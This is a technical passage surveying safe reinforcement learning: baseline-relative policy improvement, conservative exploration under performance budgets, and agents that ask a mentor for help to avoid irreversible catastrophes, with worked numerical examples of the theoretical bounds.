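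SPIBB still did well in simulation. When Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times, its average result in the worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, apart from slight failures with a low N and only 10 recorded runs. In randomly generated environments with a baseline that was already close to optimal, every other method they tested was unsafe. A neural-network version they built for a simulated helicopter improved on the baseline even in the worst tenth of runs once N was 8 or more, while a standard algorithm trained on the same data did worse than the baseline on average. The evidence for SPIBB at practical settings therefore comes from these simulations, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee to a user with a different kind of problem.

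*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces the requirement without changing the algorithm. The proof replaces each transition with a chain of yes-or-no questions about whether the environment moved to the first possible next state, then, if not, to the second, and so on. Each question has two outcomes, so the term 2^|S| disappears and N grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. A second version replaces a general inequality with an exact calculation for two-outcome events, based on the beta distribution. The table applies the formulas to the example above and to a larger problem with the same number of actions.

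| Bound | Visits per pair, 25 states | Visits per pair, 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | 32.8 million | 903 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, two outcomes | 18.3 million | 27.7 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues, beta distribution | 13.3 million | 22.5 million |

The saving is large for big problems, but the factor of 1.28 million remains. Wienhöft and colleagues say the numbers are infeasible in practice, and they too choose N by hand. In the grid task, at equal theoretical tolerance, their best version needed about half as much data as the original to start improving on the baseline.

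Knowledge about the environment can further reduce the data needed. If a floor is equally slippery everywhere, every step on it provides information about the same slip probability. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools the counts of pairs that share probabilities, and in two test tasks the method needed less than a hundredth as much data. But with pooling, one bad estimate affects many pairs, and the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors. The theoretical tolerance in that game was still about 41 with N at 200 and 19 with N at 1,000, and in a taxi simulation it was about 2,895.

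### Softer limits and unknown baselines

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N = 20, a pair with 19 visits permits no change at all and a pair with 20 permits any change. Nadjahi and colleagues replace it with a budget. In each state, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) · |new(a | s) − baseline(a | s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over actions and e(s, a) is the estimated error at that pair. The agent can make a small change to a poorly tested action or a large change to a well-tested one. This soft version did better than SPIBB in their experiments, and they offered a proof that it was safe.

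The proof assumes that the average error at the next state-action pair is at most κ times the error at the current pair, for some κ below 1/γ. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails in very simple environments. For example, a state may have one action that leads to one of n end states with equal probability. Each end state then gets about 1/n of the first state's visits. Error falls with the square root of the number of visits, so it is about √n times larger at the end states. With two end states, the ratio is at least 1.41, but κ must be below about 1.05 when the discount factor γ is 0.95. Two end states are enough to break the assumption for any discount factor above 0.707, and a large enough n breaks it for any lower one. In the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used for testing,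 Scholl and colleagues found no case where the assumption held with a discount factor above 0.6.

Their repair adds the condition that, in every state, the new policy's actions must look at least as good on average as the baseline's, judging by the returns that followed each action in the data. If the returns used for each estimate are independent, then with probability 1 − δ the shortfall is at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest possible return. The theorem is valid, but at practical settings it is no more useful than the one for SPIBB. When Scholl and colleagues tuned the repaired method for performance in random environments, they chose ε = 2 and δ = 1. At those settings, the theorem allows a shortfall of 40 times the largest possible return and a 100% chance of exceeding it. The best performer in the SPIBB family in their tests was a variant that has no proof.

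Both SPIBB and its soft version need to know the baseline's probabilities. Hospital records show what doctors did but not how likely they were to do something else. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline by counting how often each action follows each state, which is behaviour cloning in its simplest form. Their theorem adds a term to the tolerance of whichever algorithm then uses the estimate:

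extra tolerance = [2R/(1 − γ)] · √[ (3 · |S| · |A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n) ]

Here R is the largest reward per step, n is the number of recorded runs, and the chance of failure rises by 2δ′. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ′ = 0.05, about 62,000 runs keep the extra tolerance to a tenth of the maximum value. This adds little to what SPIBB already needs, so not knowing the baseline is a minor obstacle. One informal step in the proof treats the estimated policy as if it had collected the data, because the data are more probable under that policy than under the true baseline.

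### Relative pessimism

Counting visits does not work when the state is a camera image or a set of joint angles, because the same state almost never occurs twice. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) replaces the counts with an assumption about the functions the learner can represent. The algorithm, ATAC, scores each policy by its advantage over the baseline in the worst case that fits the data, an approach called relative pessimism.

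The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which they take from Kakade and Langford (2002). Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy π from then on, and let Q(s, π) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions π would choose. The lemma is

J(π) − J(baseline) = E[ Q(s, π) − Q(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

where E averages over the states and actions in the baseline's occupancy measure.

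To see why it holds, suppose an agent follows the baseline for t steps and then switches to π for good. If t is 0, its return is J(π), and as t grows, its return approaches J(baseline). Delaying the switch by one step changes only which policy picks the action at step t. On average, the delay lowers the return by γᵗ times the difference between Q(s, π) and Q(s, a) in the state the baseline has reached. Summing these reductions over all t gives J(π) − J(baseline). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the occupancy measure is normalized.

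The lemma suits recorded data because the average is over the states and actions that the baseline visited, which are the ones in the records. The missing piece is Q, since nobody has run the new policy. ATAC therefore trains a second model, called the critic, which considers many candidate functions f for Q. For each policy π, the critic picks the f that minimizes

score(π, f) + β · inconsistency(π, f)

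The score is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the data. The inconsistency measures how badly f conflicts with the environment's rewards and transitions. It is the average squared gap between f(s, a) and the expected reward plus γ times the value f gives to the next state under π. The parameter β ≥ 0 sets how much the inconsistency counts. ATAC then chooses the policy with the highest score, scoring each policy with the f that the critic picked against it.

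The proof that the winner is no worse than the baseline is short. The true Q has no inconsistency, and by the lemma its score is (1 − γ) times the policy's real advantage over the baseline. The critic's f minimizes the sum of the two terms, so its sum is no higher than the sum for the true Q. Inconsistency is never negative, so the score alone is no higher either:

score(π, f) ≤ (1 − γ) · [ J(π) − J(baseline) ]

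The score therefore never overstates a policy's advantage. The baseline's own score is zero for every f, because both terms average f over the same actions. The winner scores at least as high as the baseline, so its score, and therefore its real advantage, is at least zero.

This version of the proof assumes unlimited data. With finite data, sampling error means the guarantee again holds only up to a tolerance. The proof also assumes that the baseline collected the data and is among the policies ATAC can choose. The most demanding condition is realizability: the true Q of every policy under consideration must be among the functions available to the critic. Suppose the baseline's action earns 1 and a rival action earns 0, but the critic can represent only one function, which rates the rival 1 higher than the baseline's action. ATAC then gives the rival a score of 1 and chooses it, regardless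 of the data. A larger set of functions makes this failure less likely, but it also gives the critic more ways to lower the score of a good policy. With β = 0 and a very rich set of functions, the critic ignores rewards altogether, and Cheng and colleagues note that the method then resembles imitation by matching occupancy measures.

The argument holds for every β, which is important because an offline designer can't safely test different settings. Methods that maximize a pessimistic estimate of the return itself, without subtracting the baseline's, are guaranteed to improve only if β is well chosen. Cheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. In the task with the clearest contrast, ATAC beat the baseline for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while the other approach beat it only in a narrow range. They suggest starting at β = 0 and raising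 it gradually during live trials, since each policy along the way should be no worse than the baseline. A similar argument holds when the agent has to learn the reward from human preferences.

### Baselines that did not collect the data

A hospital may want to improve on a published treatment guideline using the records of doctors who did not follow it. ATAC cannot compare a new policy with the guideline, because its score measures a policy's advantage over whoever produced the data. Xie and colleagues' method, ARMOR, can make this comparison because it models the whole environment and keeps every model that fits the data about as well as the best one. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the guideline across those models.

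If the true environment is among those models, an assumption called realizability, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, even if the data contain none of the baseline's actions. Any guarantee of improvement also needs coverage, because without data on those actions the models may disagree so much about the baseline's return that no other policy is guaranteed to improve on it, and the method may return the baseline. The objective has the same form as Petrik and colleagues', so computing it exactly is hard in general and practical versions have to approximate it.

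Instead of subtracting the baseline's return, a cautious designer could maximize the worst-case return or minimize the worst-case regret against the best available action. Jiang and Xie give an example in which these two rules pick different actions. To see how this can happen with simple numbers, suppose action A certainly earns 4, while action B earns either 3 or 10 and the data cannot settle which. Maximizing the worst-case return selects A, because B might earn only 3. Minimizing the worst-case regret selects B, because B can fall at most 1 short of the best action, while A can fall 6 short.

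Neither minimizing regret nor maximizing the worst-case return takes the baseline into account, so either can do worse than the baseline. If the baseline takes A, minimizing regret means switching to B, which may lose 1, whereas maximizing the worst-case improvement over the baseline means keeping A.

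## Exploring within a performance budget

Data recorded from the baseline cannot show the results of actions it never took. An agent that acts for itself can try those actions, but it may collect less reward than the baseline while it learns. Conservative exploration limits this loss with the budget condition of Wu and colleagues, which keeps the agent's running total of reward at or above 1 − α times the baseline's.

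### Earning credit

Wu and colleagues work with bandits, which are decision problems without states. In each round the agent picks one action and receives a noisy reward. One of the actions is the baseline, and the agent knows its average reward, μ₀. The agent's credit is the margin by which it meets the condition:

credit after t rounds = total expected reward − (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB, computes a range of plausible average rewards for every action. It proposes the action whose range has the highest upper end, a standard way to explore. It then calculates the credit that would remain in the worst case, valuing the proposed action and all earlier exploration at the bottom of their ranges. If that credit is zero or more, the agent plays the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

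Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round, α is 0.05, and the agent knows only that a new action's average reward cannot be negative. The condition requires 0.475 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.025 to the credit. One try of the new action could reduce the credit by the full 0.475, so the agent has to play 19 baseline rounds first. In general, the agent needs (1 − α)/α baseline rounds before each such try, which is 9 if α is 0.1 and 99 if α is 0.01.

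Each try uses less of the budget as the agent learns. Suppose the new action's true average reward is 0.6, the noise has a variance of 1, there are four alternatives to the baseline, and the confidence ranges must all hold with 95% probability. By the simpler of Wu and colleagues' formulas, an action that has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries still has a worst case of zero, and the agent needs 1,900 baseline rounds to build up enough budget for those tries. After 1,000 tries, the worst case is about 0.38 and the total budget used is 99, which takes roughly 4,000 baseline rounds to build up. The total peaks at about this point. Each further try raises the worst-case reward counted for all the earlier ones, and the total falls to zero after about 3,700 tries. From then on, the agent can play the action without relying on baseline rounds.

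### The price of caution

A cruder approach is to build up all the credit an ordinary learning algorithm might need at the start, then let it run freely. Wu and colleagues calculated that this would multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, found that the approach needs far less credit than that calculation assumed. A good learner soon collects more reward than the baseline, so the credit only has to last until then. If the designer knows how far the baseline is from the best action, this approach is as good as any method, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

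Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what caution must cost. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the best action's average reward and the baseline's. On the hardest problems, any learner that explores for t rounds earns at least c√t less than the best action would have, where c depends on the size of the problem. A round with the best action would raise the credit by αμ₀ + Δ₀. Exploration therefore uses up at least

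c√t − (αμ₀ + Δ₀) · t

This expression rises at first, peaks at c²/[4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)] and then falls. The agent must cover the peak with baseline rounds, which add αμ₀ of credit each. Each of those rounds also earns Δ₀ less than the best action, which adds to the regret. In a bandit with A actions, c² is proportional to A, so the price of caution is at least of the order of

A · Δ₀ / [αμ₀ · (αμ₀ + Δ₀)]

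The extra regret from caution does not grow with the number of rounds T, while the ordinary regret from learning grows like √(AT). With μ₀ = 0.5, Δ₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, caution adds about 32 per action, leaving out constants. For five actions the total is 160, compared with an ordinary regret of about 70 after 1,000 rounds and 2,200 after a million. Caution's share of the total regret therefore shrinks as the run gets longer. Reducing α to 0.01 raises the extra regret to about 190 per action. If the baseline is already optimal, Δ₀ is zero and caution adds no regret.

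The performance lost to the constraint stays fixed only if α does. Wu and colleagues point out that if a designer sets a stricter α for longer runs, in proportion to 1/√T, this loss may grow like √T.

Wu and colleagues also consider rewards chosen by an adversary. The agent then counts the rewards it has received and assumes the next one will be zero. If the baseline's reward is fixed and no reward is negative, the condition holds with certainty, but the bound on the added regret contains 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). In the example, this factor rises from 40 to 1,600. They leave open whether the increase is necessary.

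### Features, states and policies

A company that recommends advertisements may have thousands to choose from, and would lose too much reward if it had to learn about each one separately. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) assumes that every action's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with the same unknown weights for all actions, so showing one advertisement gives information about others. The algorithm keeps the set of weights that fit the data, finds the ones under which its exploration has done worst, and explores only if the condition would hold even then. The reward lost to caution now grows with d² instead of the number of actions. In the paper's simulation, which had 100 actions and 4 features, d² is only 16. The algorithm never broke the condition there, while an unconstrained version broke it in a significant share of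 the first 1,000 rounds.

Actions in these problems do not affect later rounds. In reinforcement learning, as Garcelon and colleagues explain, an action can look safe for one step and still lead to states where the agent can no longer meet the condition. Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the credit either, because the baseline would start from a state it might never have reached by itself. Their algorithm therefore evaluates whole policies and includes a penalty for switching between them, equal to the most that a bad starting state can reduce a policy's total reward. In their test, where a manager decides each month how much stock to order, the penalty was 0.651 for a baseline that received a reward of 0.565 per step. With α at 0.05, the baseline would need about 23 steps to build up enough credit to cover it.

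In this setting, the bound on the number of baseline steps grows as √T, whereas in a bandit it grows at most logarithmically. The algorithm met the condition throughout 70,000 steps of the stock problem. The unconstrained version often violated it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

Tasks that restart after a fixed number of steps H are easier, because each episode begins afresh and the agent can treat a policy much like an action in a bandit. For S states and A actions, Yang and colleagues' lower bound on the price becomes

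S · A · H³ · Δ₀ / [αV · (αV + Δ₀)]

where V is the baseline's return per episode and Δ₀ is now the shortfall in return per episode. This price does not grow with the number of episodes either. Their own algorithm matches it up to constants and logarithms, while Garcelon and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of S · H².

These reinforcement learning methods all estimate a model of the environment, which is practical only when there are few states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) reweights past episodes instead. If a proposed policy is three times as likely to produce an episode as the mix of earlier policies was, that episode counts three times in the estimate of the proposed policy's return. The algorithm then subtracts a margin for error and checks the condition as before. The guarantee assumes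 that no policy the agent might choose differs too much from that mix, which is a form of coverage.

The condition can also protect users from a badly designed learner. Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, tested an earlier version of this method on the stock problem with a family of policies that could not express the right ordering rule. Without the condition, the learner did worse than the baseline and did not recover, but with the condition and α set to 0.1, it stayed close to the baseline.

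They also describe a looser condition that applies only at regular checkpoints. Between checkpoints, the agent may use in advance the credit that the baseline would earn before the next checkpoint. In the earlier example with α = 0.05, checkpoints every 100 rounds would let the agent make 5 blind tries at the start, as long as it then played the baseline for the other 95 rounds.

### A bad episode late in the run

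Because the budget is cumulative, the better the agent has done, the more failures the condition permits later. Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and α is 0.05. After 1,000 episodes of copying the baseline, the agent could earn nothing for 52 episodes in a row. If it had earned 12 per episode instead, it could earn nothing for 263. A sensible algorithm explores less as it learns and is unlikely to fail for this long, but the guarantee does not prevent it.

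This is hard to defend when each episode involves a different person. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of patients and students. Good results for earlier patients do not compensate a later one for a harmful treatment.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies the condition to every episode separately. The expected return of each episode's policy must be at most κ below the baseline's. The agent can no longer save up budget across episodes, so it has to fit its exploration into each one. The paper's algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first few steps and an exploratory policy for the rest. It switches as early as it can while keeping the worst-case return above the threshold. It then mixes in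 some of the policy that switches one step earlier, until the worst case just meets the threshold.

The bound on the performance lost to caution still does not grow with the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. As κ shrinks, it grows like 1/κ², while the lower bound for the cumulative condition grows only like 1/κ. The gap may come partly from the stricter condition and partly from slack in the proof. In small simulated environments, StepMix learned the optimal policy without violating the condition, while an unconstrained algorithm violated it in early episodes. Li and colleagues also show that StepMix can work with a baseline learned from recorded data, although the number of recorded runs it needs grows like 1/κ².

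An algorithm can meet a condition on expected return and still harm individuals. Li and colleagues' other algorithm, EpsMix, randomly chooses between the baseline and the exploratory policy before each episode. If the baseline earns 10, the threshold is 9.5 and the exploratory policy's worst case is 0, EpsMix can explore in one episode out of 20 on average. The expected return averaged over this random choice meets the threshold, but a patient who gets the exploratory policy may face an expected return of 0.

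Xu and colleagues use a stricter measure that adds up the losses within an episode and ignores the gains:

Σₜ max(0, V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)) ≤ η

V(s) is the baseline's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is its expected return after action a in that state. Gains don't offset losses, so an action that loses 0.4 followed by one that gains 0.4 still uses up 0.4 of the budget η. The baseline is the best cautious policy that the data so far support, so the standard rises as the agent learns.

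An agent that used up its budget at the start of every episode would never learn about the later stages. Xu and colleagues' agent therefore records the state where it had to stop exploring. In later episodes, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then explores from there. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the agent met the condition most of the time and violated it far less often than Garcelon and colleagues' method, which has only a cumulative budget.

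### Losses that credit cannot cover

For any exploration to be possible under this condition, Xu and colleagues have to assume that no single action can reduce performance by more than η/2, whatever policy follows it. They also assume that every policy gets from any state to any other within H/2 steps on average. They note that without such assumptions, any exploration could violate the condition. A drug dose that might kill the patient violates these assumptions, unless η is so large that the budget would permit a death.

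The cumulative budget also fails when a loss is permanent. In the bandit example, the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.05. Suppose an untried action may lead to a state like Hell, where every action earns nothing. After 1,000 baseline rounds, the agent has 25 of credit. The bandit rule allows the agent to try the action because it counts only 0.475 against that credit. But if the action leads to Hell, the agent loses another 0.475 in every later round, and playing the baseline no longer earns any credit back. The credit runs out after 52 rounds, and the agent falls further behind for the rest of the run.

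The agent would need 19 baseline rounds for every round still to come to cover such a loss in full. In a run of 10,000 rounds, it would have to play the baseline 9,500 times before trying the action, and in a run with no fixed end it could never try it. A performance budget therefore suits mistakes whose harm ends when the agent stops making them, such as showing a poor web page. Where a single mistake can do permanent harm, the agent has to learn about an action without trying it, for example by asking a mentor.

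## Asking the demonstrator for help where mistakes are permanent

An agent that can ask a mentor can find out whether an action is safe without trying it. Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a backup driver in an autonomous car and a doctor who oversees surgical AI and can take over. If the agent asked at every step, it would match the mentor exactly, but the mentor would be choosing every action. Plaut and colleagues therefore want both the regret against the mentor and the number of queries to grow more slowly than the number of steps T. They prove that an agent can achieve both in a single run with no resets, where some mistakes are permanent and the agent may never see the same state twice. Their regret compares separate runs of the agent and the mentor, so it counts permanent losses in full.

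### The rule for asking

The agent keeps a memory of states in which it asked for help and the action the mentor took in each. It also has a default policy, which is its current best guess at what the mentor would do. At each step, the agent

1. computes the action the default policy proposes;
2. finds the nearest state in memory where the mentor took that same action;
3. takes the proposed action if that state is within a distance ε;
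4. otherwise asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.

Suppose the state is the size of a spot on an X-ray, the actions are to discharge the patient or order a biopsy, and ε is 0.3 mm. The memory holds two of the mentor's answers: discharge at 2 mm and biopsy at 5 mm. For a spot of 2.1 mm, the default proposes discharge, and the nearest remembered discharge is 0.1 mm away, so the agent discharges the patient. For a spot of 3.2 mm, the default again proposes discharge, but the nearest remembered discharge is 1.2 mm away, so the agent asks the mentor, who orders a biopsy.

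If the next spot measures 3.1 mm and the default is still discharge, the agent asks again. It has just stored an answer for 3.2 mm, but that answer was a biopsy, so it is no evidence that discharge would be safe. An agent that measured the distance to any stored state would have treated 3.1 mm as familiar and discharged the patient.

If the agent asked for help only in unfamiliar states, it would never discover the mistakes its default policy makes in familiar ones. At each step, it therefore also asks with a small fixed probability, k/T, however familiar the state is. In the version that Plaut and colleagues write out in full, the default policy is a weighted vote among candidate policies, and each random query lowers the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor.

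DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, also has the demonstrator label states the agent has reached, but only after the agent has acted. Here the demonstrator answers before the agent acts, which matters if the action could be fatal.

### Three reductions

The proof starts from a problem in which nothing can go badly wrong and adds difficulties one at a time. Each step is a reduction, which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

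The starting point is ordinary prediction. The agent guesses the mentor's action at every step and then sees the right answer. If the mentor's policy is among the candidates, known algorithms make at most about d · log T + 1/σ wrong guesses, where d measures how complicated the candidate policies are and σ how spread out the next state is. The first reduction lets the agent see the answer on only about k of the T steps, chosen at random. Each wrong guess on those steps then stands for about T/k wrong guesses overall, so the bound becomes

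wrong guesses ≤ (T/k) · (d · log k + 1/σ), up to a constant

The second reduction adds permanent harm. Each step now has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole run without one. A low average risk isn't enough, because an extra risk of one in a million per step gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over a million steps. The total extra risk has to shrink as the run gets longer, which is a much stronger requirement than sublinear regret.

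The distance rule makes this possible by limiting the harm from each wrong guess. When the agent acts without asking, the mentor took the same action in some state within ε. If similar states call for similar treatment, in a sense made precise below, the action adds at most Lε to the risk, where L is a constant. Therefore

total extra risk ≤ Lε · (number of wrong guesses)

For a million steps, states described by two numbers, and L = 1, Plaut and colleagues' settings give ε = 0.01 and k = 100,000. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the default makes about 10 wrong guesses and each adds at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.1. The proof needs both the distance rule and a good default. Any one of the 10 wrong guesses could be fatal without the distance rule, and an agent that copied the nearest stored answer instead of using a good default might add 0.01 to the risk at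 every step.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, had already proved a result of this kind for one algorithm. Their algorithm needed more queries, about 250,000 in the same example, and their result covered only avoiding catastrophe. They left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward where some actions are irreversible.

### Loss from states and loss from actions

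The third reduction answers that question without changing the algorithm. It uses the split of regret into a loss from the agent's states and a loss from its actions.

The part due to states is harder to bound. Whenever the agent acts differently from the mentor, the probabilities for its next state may differ slightly, and these differences can build up over the run. We can bound them by choosing a convenient definition of "catastrophe". For each step, we can pick any set of states and say that the agent avoids catastrophe if its next state is in that set. The second reduction holds for every such choice, including the one that gives the largest differences, so the sum of the differences is at most R, the bound on total extra risk.

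It follows that at any moment, the agent's chance of being in any given set of states is within R of the mentor's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in the agent's states instead of the mentor's costs at most R per step on average. The whole bound is

regret ≤ T · R (from states) + R (from actions)

The second term assumes that the reward also changes little when the agent borrows an action from a similar state. Without that assumption, the second term becomes the number of wrong guesses. In the example, R is 0.1, so the states account for up to 100,000 of lost reward and the actions for at most 10. Nearly all of the loss the guarantee allows therefore comes from the small chance that the agent ends up somewhere it can't get back from. An agent with a 10% chance of going to Hell on its first step would also lose about 100,000.

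### One run, every reward

The agent never observes a reward. Its behaviour depends only on the states it sees and the answers it gets, so a single run satisfies the bound for every reward between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues chose this setting because in real life people can observe whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was.

For a designer who can't write down the true reward, the most attractive property of this result is that it doesn't require a proxy reward. The designer doesn't have to learn one, and the agent has none to exploit. Imitation by matching occupancy measures doesn't require a proxy reward either, but it gives no protection when the agent strays into states the demonstrations don't cover. In this result, the agent asks the demonstrator for help in those states.

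As with imitation, a bound that holds for every reward also limits how far the agent can exceed the mentor. The agent also can't learn from a near miss. Plaut and colleagues mention a person who becomes more careful about food after food poisoning, which their model can't represent.

The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none is available, it may be better to avoid the application.

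### What has to be true

The central assumption is local generalization. Write m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) for the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action a. The assumption is that for all states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · (distance from s to s′)

The condition means that the mentor's answer from a similar state is almost as good as the right answer. The mentor may act differently in two neighbouring states, as long as either action would be acceptable in both. For the result about rewards, the same condition applies to the probabilities of the next state.

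Whether this is plausible depends on how the designer describes the state. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would break the condition in a description that recorded only size. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place those two spots far apart. This is fair. The agent also doesn't need to know L or have the description, only the distance to the nearest relevant state in memory. But that distance must reflect which differences matter for safety. Two camera images of a junction may differ in only the few pixels that show whether the light is red or green. If the distance between them is small and the default is wrong, the agent drives on without asking, and the proof no longer applies.

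Plaut and colleagues compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. Some Bayesian agents judge novelty by a prior over programs instead of a distance. Still, some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. Plaut and colleagues show that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy is simple.

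The mentor's policy must also come from a known class of limited complexity. For two actions, the usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of states on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. For example, rules of the form "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than a certain size" have VC dimension 1, because some rules order a biopsy for a given spot and others don't, but no rule orders one for only the smaller of two spots.

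Limited complexity is necessary even when local generalization holds. The 2024 paper proves this by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into sections. In each section one action is perfectly safe, the other is slightly risky, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, L = 1 and an agent that asks 1,000 times, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections and picks the wrong action in about half of them. It makes around 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 0.000025 each, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

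A low VC dimension is enough only if the agent's next state is partly random. The number σ measures this randomness, and no set of states may have a probability more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution. If the next state can be chosen exactly, as in a deterministic world, the theorem instead requires a low Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that is infinite even for the biopsy rule when size varies continuously.

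### The price in many dimensions

Let n be the number of coordinates in the description of the state. Apart from constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues' bounds on regret and on queries both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Dividing by T gives T^(−1/(2n+2)), which is the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, the average shortfall per step, and the extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run. The table shows the results for a million steps.

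| Coordinates | Distance threshold ε | Queries | Share of steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.1 | 320,000 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 530,000 | 53% | 10²² |

With ten coordinates, the agent asks for help on more than half of its steps, and its extra risk of catastrophe is still about 53%. At a thousand steps per second, the agent would need about 300 billion years to bring both figures down to 10%.

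The constants make this worse. The proof counts the queries in unfamiliar states by working out how many points more than ε apart can fit into the region the agent visits. For each action, the formula contains a factor of about 3 with two coordinates and about 1,100 with ten. With ten coordinates and a region 1 unit across, the bound does not drop below one query per step until the run is longer than 10³³ steps. Doubling the region's width makes the bound another 1,024 times larger. The regret bound also has the factor d · log T + 1/σ, which is about 15 for a million steps even when d and σ are both 1. This raises the bound for two coordinates from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, which is more than the agent could lose. The theorem shows that an agent can be safe and eventually self-sufficient, but it doesn't certify an agent for any run of realistic length.

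An actual agent might do much better than this, because the number of queries in unfamiliar states depends on which states it visits. If states are described by ten coordinates but lie close to a two-dimensional surface, far fewer well-separated points fit among them. The exponent comes from the difficulty of learning by similarity in a large space and has little to do with irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, although it assumes that every mistake is recoverable.

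Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with an empty memory, and they suggest that recordings of the mentor could improve the bounds significantly. With two coordinates, the agent asks the mentor for help about 10,000 times because a state is unfamiliar and about 100,000 times at random to train its default. Recordings could fill the memory and begin training the default before the agent takes its first step. They might take little extra effort to make, since the mentor can produce them during ordinary work.

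Nobody has yet proved how many requests for help this would save. Recordings show only the states the mentor visits, so the agent would still have to ask once its own mistakes took it elsewhere. Behaviour cloning fails in those same unrecorded states, so a cloned policy that asks for help when it reaches them seems more practical than cloning or asking alone.

### A safe advisor who is sometimes right

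An agent that knows the reward can try to outperform its advisor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) measures regret against the optimal policy in environments with traps, which are states that permanently lower the reward the agent can get. At each step, the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor and observes the advisor's action. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some p.

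Such an advisor can be very bad at the task. If no action is dangerous, an advisor that picks at random among four actions is sane for any p below a quarter. Copying it would earn a poor return, but the agent can learn from its choices which actions are safe, then work out for itself which of those are good.

The agent begins with N hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief in each, and plans the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff η, because otherwise a very unlikely hypothesis could keep it delegating forever.

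This limits the number of delegations because each one is informative. The agent delegates when its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, and watching the advisor helps to settle the disagreement. The initial uncertainty is log N, and each delegation removes at least an amount of order ηp on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

log N / (ηp)

With ten hypotheses, p = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this is about 2,300.

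Kosoy sets η according to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The regret then grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of a million steps, the regret is about 32,000 and the number of delegations is 32, far fewer than the queries in the table. With ten hypotheses, four actions and p = 0.1, however, the other factors raise the number of delegations to about 13,500. They also raise the regret bound to more than twice the largest possible loss, even if recoverable mistakes cause no loss.

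The better rates depend on strong assumptions. The agent must know the reward function, the true hypothesis must be on a finite list, and the number of states must be finite. The earlier post *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* shows how much knowing the reward helps. In a previous version of the method, only the advisor could see the reward, and the proof needed an advisor whose most likely action was always optimal.

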